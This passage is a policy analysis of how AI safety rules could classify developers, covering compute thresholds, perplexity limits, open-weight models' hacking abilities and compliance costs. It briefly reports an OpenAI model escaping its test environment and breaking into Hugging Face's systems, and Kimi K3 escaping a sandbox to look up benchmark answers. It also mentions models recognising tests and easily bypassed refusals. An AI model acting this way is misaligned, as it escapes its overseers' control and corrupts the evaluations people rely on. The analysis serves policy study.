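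Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. In this later stage of training, the developer gives the model tasks such as mathematics problems and rewards it for succeeding. The EU and California count the operations used in this stage, but each may add more capability than an operation used in pretraining. The best evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On Anthropic's internal composite capability score, GPT-4o got 127 and o1 got 142.5. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run, got only 137.

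OpenAI has not said how much compute o1's reinforcement learning took, so outsiders can't calculate how the two kinds of training compare per unit of compute. But the timing of recent progress is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the leading labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

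Developers and users can also make a model more capable by using more computation per answer, either to let it reason for longer or to produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can usually substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26. The saving may be larger in mathematics and coding, but it also takes more computation per answer. Neither the EU nor the American threshold counts this computation, and a user can add it after release without the developer knowing. Users have to pay for it with every answer, which makes large-scale misuse expensive but does little to stop an attacker who needs only one good answer.

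Some dangerous models are trained with far less compute than the regulatory thresholds. Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to search for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, but President Trump revoked it in 2025, and the laws that followed apply to general-purpose models.

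#### Disputes over what to count

Even without any new technique, two people counting in good faith could get different compute totals for the same model. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model, spends 3 × 10^25 operations on each, and releases the best one. The total is 3 × 10^25 if only the released version counts and 1.2 × 10^26 if all four do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out discarded versions of a model when counting training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argued in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this would let developers hide much of their work, and that developers should count everything they spend on a project. Their example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. V3 had learned partly from a stronger model, R1, and that figure did not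 include the cost of training R1.

Casper and his co-authors would let developers leave two kinds of compute out of their totals. The first is compute used purely to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage safety testing. The second is the compute behind open models downloaded free from someone else, because the downloader often can't find out how much was used. This second exception leaves a large gap, since a company that improves a powerful open model could end up with a very capable system and a very small compute total.

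The same dispute came up in November 2026 among people who want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to develop new capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observed that the simplest rule would count all of a company's work. They preferred to exclude some safety and product work, but thought it better to count a harmless activity by mistake than to miss one that speeds up progress.

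### How many models will pass each line

Critics also worry that a fixed compute threshold will catch too many models as computing gets cheaper. The most detailed forecast is in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They assumed that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They also assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models at least a tenth the size of the largest typically took about 90% of the total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the split between large and small models, and the share of training compute going to the single largest run.

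| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The totals are cumulative and include models released anywhere in the world, so no single regulator would have to deal with all of them. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within the ranges, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years, which makes the check weaker evidence. Epoch AI's projection is similar in size, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

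In April 2025, public estimates put about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, roughly on course for the 2025 median forecasts. Counts for 2026 are less reliable because labs keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated Anthropic's. If they have also overestimated other labs' compute, fewer models than forecast have passed 10^26.

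If developers were reaching the same abilities with less compute, large numbers of harmless models would enter the top class later than critics feared. That would weaken one criticism of the threshold but strengthen another, because more of the capable models would fall below it.

The forecast also gives a rough estimate of how many more models Anthropic's proposal would cover. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 and 77 above 10^25, so lowering the threshold tenfold would about triple the number covered. Limiting the change to large developers would reduce the increase. The added work seems manageable if the duties are a report and some tests, but less so if each model needs an outside audit.

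### Compute as a first filter

Maldonado argued that the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration picked it when no model on the market had reached it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. As training becomes more efficient, two models with identical abilities can fall under different rules. Developers of harmless models then pay for risk assessments they don't need, while dangerous models trained with less compute are exempt.

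Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They reply that it should only decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, proposed that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that the government restrict a model only if the tests find any. Without the threshold, start-ups would have to pay for expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly can't help anyone build a weapon.

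Testing only the largest models could save a lot of money. Suppose a full set of tests costs $200,000 (an invented figure) and developers release 2,000 models in a year. Testing all of them would cost $400 million, while testing the 30 largest would cost $6 million.

This answers the complaint about harmless models well, because the second stage can exempt them. It doesn't address dangerous models below the compute threshold, since nobody tests those. This gap looked small in 2024, when Transformer could say that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear above the threshold first. Anthropic's disclosure makes that reasoning much harder to rely on.

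The American states also did not adopt the system the reply describes, since their duties apply regardless of test results. The EU's system is closer to a filter, because its threshold creates only a presumption and officials can also designate models below it.

Transformer suggested extending the rules to models trained with little compute if their abilities are similar to those of models above the compute threshold. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 had done this by including models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, the draft would have kept covering models with that level of ability, however little compute they came to need. Common benchmarks cost far less to run than tests of whether a model can help with weapons. If a basic set cost $2,000 per model, screening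 the other 1,970 models in the example would add about $4 million to the $6 million, and would catch many of the models that the compute filter misses.

### Testing capabilities directly

Maldonado wanted Congress to go further and have a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would be much closer to the danger itself than one based on training compute. It would also treat a distilled model and an expensively trained one alike if they could do the same things.

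But test results come only after training, so duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, would have to rest on a forecast. The results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some techniques match more than a twentyfold increase. A developer that hoped to stay in the lower class could test without these techniques. Even a thorough tester can miss an ability that nobody expected.

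Tests also go out of date quickly. In a November report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it more than triples in six months, so a test that separates strong models from weak ones in January may be too easy for all of them by July. The risk that models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently is also growing.

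Composite scores such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, are easier to keep current because new benchmarks can replace old ones. But a score of 150 does not correspond to any particular danger, since a model could reach 150 by being excellent at coding while knowing little about pathogens. These scores are more useful for deciding which models need closer testing than for deciding which are safe.

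### A line that moves with the leader

Another option is to cover every model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest one. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (the 90% range is roughly 6 to 35), with no upward trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. Their version would fix the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period, so developers would know whether their models were covered.

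The drawback of this stability is that a model can fall below the line just because another lab trained a bigger one. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations, so that the line is at 5 × 10^25, and then a lab completes a run ten times larger. The line moves up to 5 × 10^26. A start-up that now trains a model with 10^26 operations has no duties, although it would have had them for the same model a few months earlier. If that model can help someone make a pathogen, it is as dangerous now as it would have been then.

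Kumar and Manning noted that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the leaders. A model that trails the leaders may pose less danger of cyberattacks, because defenders can use the best models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Trailing seems much less likely to reduce the danger of biological weapons, since better models don't quickly give a population vaccines. A relative threshold therefore makes sense for finding new dangers at the frontier, but it needs to be paired with a fixed threshold for known dangers.

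Measuring distance from the largest training run in compute would also continue to miss some efficient developers. If the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and another lab builds an equally good model with 5 × 10^25, a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run, or 10^26, would miss the second lab.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that takes account of better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average surprise of the model at each token of a text it has not seen before:

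L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain gets a lower loss from the same compute, and so moves closer to the limit.

OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematics model as if it were choosing among 2.1.

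Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He meant the limits to pace the leading labs, but a government could use the same number as a threshold for safety duties and would face the same technical difficulties.

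Different labs' loss figures aren't directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,430, its loss is 0.70, and it appears to be almost at Pachocki's window. A regulator could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. It would also need to test every model on the same text and keep that text secret so that no developer could train on it. At present each lab uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported.

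#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most serious objection is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability measure against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own data support Kaplan here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Pachocki said that the limits should use other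 measurements too, so the objection applies mainly to using perplexity alone.

Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to cheat. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, and this would cost almost nothing. Compute is harder to fake because training uses chips and electricity whatever the developer reports. The objection matters less among a few labs that all want a limit to work, since they might trust or inspect one another's figures. But a company trying to avoid legal duties would have a strong reason to make its loss look bad.

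His third concern was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Outsiders will find this the hardest of his objections to assess, since most of the evidence is Anthropic's.

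Kaplan suggested also tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they raise the same problems as capability testing. Loss has the advantage that a developer can use it to forecast a model's strength before the later training begins.

Perplexity would be least useful for classifying small companies. A start-up that downloads an open model and improves it with reinforcement learning has done no pretraining. The only perplexity figure from pretraining would be the original developer's, and it would stay the same however capable the start-up made its version.

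## How much of the risk comes from smaller developers?

Smaller developers probably account for a large share of the risk that criminals will misuse AI and a smaller share of the risk that a developer will lose control of a model. Nobody has measured either share. The best evidence is about how soon other developers match the leaders in hacking ability and what kinds of model attackers use.

### Why the riskier developer should do more

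The contributor-pays principle holds that whoever adds more risk should do more to reduce it. It comes largely from arguments about pollution. If a factory dumps waste in a river, its owner keeps the profit while people downstream get dirty water. In *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that when one party has gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent, they can fairly demand that it take on extra burdens at least equal to the advantage it took. From this and two other arguments about wealth and poverty, Shue concluded that rich countries should pay most of the cost of dealing with climate change.

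Shue's argument is based on past gains, and most AI start-ups have hardly any. The forward-looking version, usually called "polluter pays", fits them better. Whether a developer has 30 staff or 100,000, if it releases a risky model, it keeps the revenue or the reputation while other people bear the risk of an attack.

Economists arrive at a similar rule by asking how much care is efficient. Their answer is that a developer should keep adding precautions as long as each one prevents more expected harm than it costs. Suppose a $1 million test would lower the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The expected saving is

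0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million,

so the developer should run the test. If its model were so weak that the test would lower the chance by only 0.001 points, the saving would be $100,000 and the test would be a waste. The developer's revenue does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

A government could follow both Shue's argument, which is about who should bear the cost, and the economists' argument, which is about who should act. For instance, it could require a start-up to run the test, with taxpayers covering the cost.

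### Risk compared with what?

To apply the principle, a regulator has to know how much risk a developer adds. The natural way to find out is to compare the risk with the developer's model to the risk without it. If a start-up posts the weights of a model that can write malware, and anyone can already download an equally capable one, attackers gain almost nothing, so the release adds very little risk even though the model is dangerous.

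This comparison goes wrong when several developers do the same thing. Suppose two start-ups release equally dangerous open models that together create a 2% chance of a catastrophe. Removing either model would leave the chance at 2%, because attackers would use the other. The comparison therefore attributes no risk to either start-up, which can't be right, because removing both models would eliminate it.

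Game theorists usually handle such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have arrived. Whichever start-up comes first adds 2% and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 1%. With ten identical models, each developer's share would be 0.2%. That seems a fair way to divide blame or costs, but it's a poor guide to prevention, because stopping one of the ten releases wouldn't reduce the risk, and stopping the earliest would only delay it until the next release.

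California's SB 53 avoids part of this difficulty. Its exclusion for publicly available information does not treat other AI models as public sources, so a developer cannot excuse its own model's output by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

### Adding up, and the weakest link

Whether it helps to regulate only large developers depends on how the risks from different developers combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Other common goods depend on everyone's total contribution.

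Take two AI developers, one large and one small, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these are separate accidents, either of which could happen without the other, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 4.0%.

If a law makes the large developer cut its risk to 0.5% but exempts the small one, the combined chance falls by more than a third, to 1 − 0.995 × 0.98, or about 2.5%.

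Suppose instead that the danger is a single malicious user who picks whichever of the two models is more likely to help. The chance of a catastrophe is then the larger of the two figures. The law leaves it at 2%, because the user goes to the small developer.

| How the risks combine | Both at 2% | Large developer cut to 0.5% | Both cut to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
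| The user picks the weakest link | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Real attackers fall somewhere between these extremes. Some use whatever model they already know, so better safeguards on popular models would stop a few of them. Attackers also care about how capable a model is. Suppose a leading lab's model could carry out 50% of the attacks a criminal wants to try, but its safeguards block 90% of attempts, which leaves 5%. A start-up's open model could carry out only 20% but has no working safeguards. The criminal does better with the start-up's model, and stronger safeguards at the leading lab would not prevent those attacks.

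For harder attacks that only the leading lab's model can manage, the start-up's figure is zero, so halving what gets past the lab's safeguards halves the risk. The weakest-link argument therefore applies only to abilities that the less guarded model has, and a lot depends on how long it takes to acquire the ones it lacks.

### How far behind the followers are

We have good theoretical reason to expect followers to reach any given ability eventually. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that developers that were already rich get better models for the same money. The leaders can therefore stay ahead even as the abilities they reached earlier spread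 to other developers.

The access effect can be fast. A training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million on the chips common in 2024. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, training an equally capable model two years later would cost $140 million ÷ 2^(24/9), or about $22 million, even with no improvement in chips. That is close to what Arcee spent on Trinity.

Most of the available measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of leading open models on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open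 model, was 177 days behind. This gap isn't new, since several important open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

Open models may lag further behind on tests that developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. This may be because some developers tune their open models to well-known tests.

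The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a set of simulated networks. One of these networks involves a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI probably underrated the open models slightly, because it did not try hard to get the best out of them.

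A later comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the gap had not narrowed further. It put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The two studies used different tests, so the difference between four months and seven may not mean much.

When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. In its data, the length of tasks closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.7 times as long as open models could. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

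These figures describe open-weight developers, who are not always small. Amazon, for example, is one of the richest companies in the world. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes Moonshot as a start-up, but its Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. A company like Arcee that trains its own model from scratch probably trails the leaders by longer, but any start-up can instead download Kimi K3.1 Pro, improve it, and begin about three months behind.

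### What attackers use

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attributed the rise to hacking software that had become widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally built the software to test their clients' defences, and it directs a model through an attack. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on the developer's own computers.

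This is official evidence that attackers use open models, but only moderate evidence about smaller developers' share of the harm. The resellers provide access to closed models, some of which presumably come from the largest developers, and the NCSC doesn't separate this route from the use of open models. The agency also said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. AI did add to the risk by making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, although most such attacks would fall far below the law's definition of a catastrophe.

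Open models are appealing partly because they cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Opus. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

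Safeguards did little to prevent hacking in the official tests of open models. AISI met only occasional refusals, which it easily got around. TechInformed reported that when AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations. A closed developer can at least watch for misuse, ban users, and improve its safeguards after a failure, but a developer loses all of those options once the weights are public.

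Open models also help defenders, and a fair estimate of a developer's contribution to risk should subtract that benefit. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thought this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The NCSC's observation that attackers are succeeding against old, fixable weaknesses supports Papadatos's view, at least for now.

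### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot is the clearest example of a follower trying to limit the risk it adds. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reported that Moonshot did this to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of open models' hacking abilities. This reasoning is close to comparing the world with and without the model.

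Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

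Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score by 9.5 points. But attackers could use DeepSeek's open model instead, so the best hacking score available from an open model fell from 90.5% to 85.7%, a drop of 4.8 points, or about half as much. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, the best available score would have fallen by the full 9.5 points.

Moonshot met its stated aim, since its model came out below the existing limit. But the aim is weak because the limit rises whenever anyone releases something stronger. The released model also solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier, so ordinary progress far outweighed the cuts. An attacker with suitable data might be able to train some of the missing skill back in, although that is more work than getting around a refusal.

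It's unclear how far Moonshot acted out of concern for safety. A week before the release, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, as InternetUA noted. Moonshot may have been preparing for those rules. The cuts seem to have done little harm to the model's performance in ordinary programming, where Moonshot reported a score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test. A developer that gives its weights away can therefore still take at least one precaution.

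### Where new dangers start

The main argument for concentrating on large developers is that they reach dangerous abilities first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3, which was then the newest large open model. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Full success meant being able to run any code the attacker chose. According to TechInformed, K3 managed this on none of the tasks, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these figures reflect what the models could do, and the public versions would have refused more often. The testers also gave K3 a smaller set of tests than usual.

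In July 2026, the leading labs' safeguards mattered a great deal for attacks of that difficulty, while K3's lack of safeguards hardly mattered. The leading labs' models were also improving faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that in December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

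Public comparisons probably understate the leaders' advantage, because labs use their strongest models internally before they release them. Raschka noted that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab had a model for three months before releasing it, a developer that matched the model three months after its release would be six months behind.

But being first only settles who is responsible for the early months. Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that the leaders' head start should be used to prepare defences, and AISI described the lag in a similar way. How much of the total risk comes later depends on how well this preparation goes. Suppose a leading lab's guarded model gains a new ability, and misuse of it has a 0.05% chance each month of causing a catastrophe. Six months later an unguarded open model has the same ability, and the chance rises to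 0.2% a month. Over two years the total is about

(6 × 0.05%) + (18 × 0.2%) = 3.9%,

and more than nine-tenths of it comes after the open release. If defenders use the six months so well that the later chance is only 0.02% a month, the total falls to about 0.7%, and nearly half of it comes from the leader's head start.

These monthly figures are invented, but they suggest treating hacking and biological weapons differently. Vaccines take much longer to deliver than software fixes, so the later, unguarded period would probably be the more dangerous one for biological weapons. Rules that bind only the leading developers would then mostly delay that risk.

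### Misuse, loss of control and theft

Developers behind the frontier matter most for misuse risk, because attackers can choose which model to use. Misuse is also the risk for which large developers can most fairly complain that a careless rival undermines their safety efforts. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities covers certain closed models but leaves out open ones. The framework can give early warning of a new ability, but it does not address the model an attacker is likely to choose a few months later.

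Loss of control works more like the separate accidents in the example above. A model that escapes from one lab's computers can do harm even if every other lab is careful, so better precautions at a large developer reduce the total risk whatever the others do. The most serious known case began at a leading developer, OpenAI. In July 2026 one of its models found previously unknown software flaws, got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) described the incident as an AI completing every stage of a real-world cyberattack on its own.

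Developers behind the frontier have had smaller accidents of the same kind. Constantin reported that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Two incidents are far too few to calculate each group's share of the risk, and outsiders rarely learn what happens inside any lab. On present evidence, the leading labs probably account for most of this risk, because a more capable model can do more damage if it escapes and these labs run the most capable models for long periods on their own systems. Their share could shrink as more companies run models as capable as today's best, especially if those companies have fewer people monitoring the models.

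Theft is mainly a risk for closed models. Leading labs have the most to protect, because stealing their weights would give a thief the strongest model immediately, rather than months later, and without the lab's monitoring. But a thief willing to accept a slightly weaker model can choose the developer with the worst security, so a small company with a closed model close to the frontier could be the easiest target.

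A developer that publishes its weights has little left to steal. But Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts, and that version solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks. If Moonshot has kept those weights, anyone who stole them would have a better hacking model than the released one.

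## Should duties follow a developer's resources?

A developer's resources indicate how much safety work it can afford, but they are a poor guide to how much its models need. Most proposals for a financial test try to address this by measuring spending on AI, which is more closely related to danger than sales or staff numbers are.

### The ability to pay

The ability-to-pay principle holds that when people have to share a cost, those who can bear it with the least sacrifice should pay the most. Henry Shue used a version of it alongside the argument about past gains. He thought that among parties who all have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most, whoever caused the problem. On this view, a rich country that had never burned coal would still owe more than a poor one.

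Shue's principle that the rich should contribute more works less well for companies than for countries, because companies don't make sacrifices the way people do. When a start-up pays for an audit, the money comes from its investors, staff or customers. The investors may be far richer than the pension savers who own shares in Google. The moral case for sparing a start-up is therefore weaker than the case for sparing a poor country, though a duty that closed the start-up would still put its staff out of work. The principle also gives no reason for anyone else to contribute nothing.

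The economic argument is stronger and doesn't depend on sympathy for small firms. The hypothetical duty of $2 million a year would cost a company with $500 million in sales 0.4% of its revenue, and a company with $50 million in sales 4%. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the duty would cost the larger company 4% of its profit and the smaller one 40%.

In practice, compliance costs often don't shrink in proportion to a firm's size. AEI Journal on Government and Society's *Readings of Particular Interest* described a 1980s survey of what American firms paid to change their inventory accounting method. The average firm paid more than $35,000. Firms with under $5 million in yearly sales paid $23,000, about two-thirds as much, which was 30% of their profits in an average year.

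In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) worked out when such costs justify lighter rules. They modelled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others. Collecting the tax imposes costs on both the firm and the regulator, and firms differ in size because some have better managers. Brock and Evans found that if compliance is relatively cheaper for large firms, tiered rules can, under certain circumstances, leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

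Suppose a duty costs a factory $2 million to meet and prevents a tenth of the harm the factory causes. If a large factory causes $100 million of harm, the duty prevents $10 million of it, well above the cost of complying. If a small factory causes $5 million of harm, the duty prevents only $0.5 million, so exempting that factory saves society $1.5 million.

This works because the small factory's harm is small. If a small AI developer's model could do as much harm as a large developer's, the duty would prevent $10 million of harm at each, and exempting the small developer would cost society $8 million. So the economics of tiering supports lighter duties for developers that are both small and fairly harmless, but it supports exempting a small developer with a dangerous model only where the duty costs more than the harm it prevents.

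### What frontier rules cost to follow

The most detailed published estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the strictest draft of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, before legislators settled on the final text. It counted extra testing by the developer's own staff, testing by outsiders, and paperwork. Adding up its figures gives these totals for each model:

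| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the cost of compliance grows only 1.7-fold. Paperwork costs €360,000 in every row. The cost of internal testing grows slowly because The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen testing by a third.

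The Future Society called these costs negligible and urged stricter rules even for models at 10^24. But its investment figures are for a developer that buys its own chips and has about half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. A lean start-up spends much less. Arcee's Trinity, which belongs in the top row, cost roughly $20 million to train, and that row's compliance cost would have added 4% to 5%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting the weights against theft, which could be large.

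American officials estimated a much lower cost for a narrower duty. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report to it every quarter. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a post on LessWrong, the bureau expected this to take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly $33,000 at $100 an hour. Three trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, guessed that a company might pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, about 17 to 24 times as much. Pundi X makes cryptocurrency payment systems for shops, so Wan's guess was not based on experience of training frontier models.

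All of these figures are lower than the hypothetical $2 million, though a developer that released several models a year would pay some of the costs several times. They are also small compared with the cost of training at the American threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written before the California bill was final, estimated the cost of a 10^26 training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. Even $2 million would be about 2.5% of the cost of an $80 million run, so a company that can afford the run can almost certainly afford the duties.

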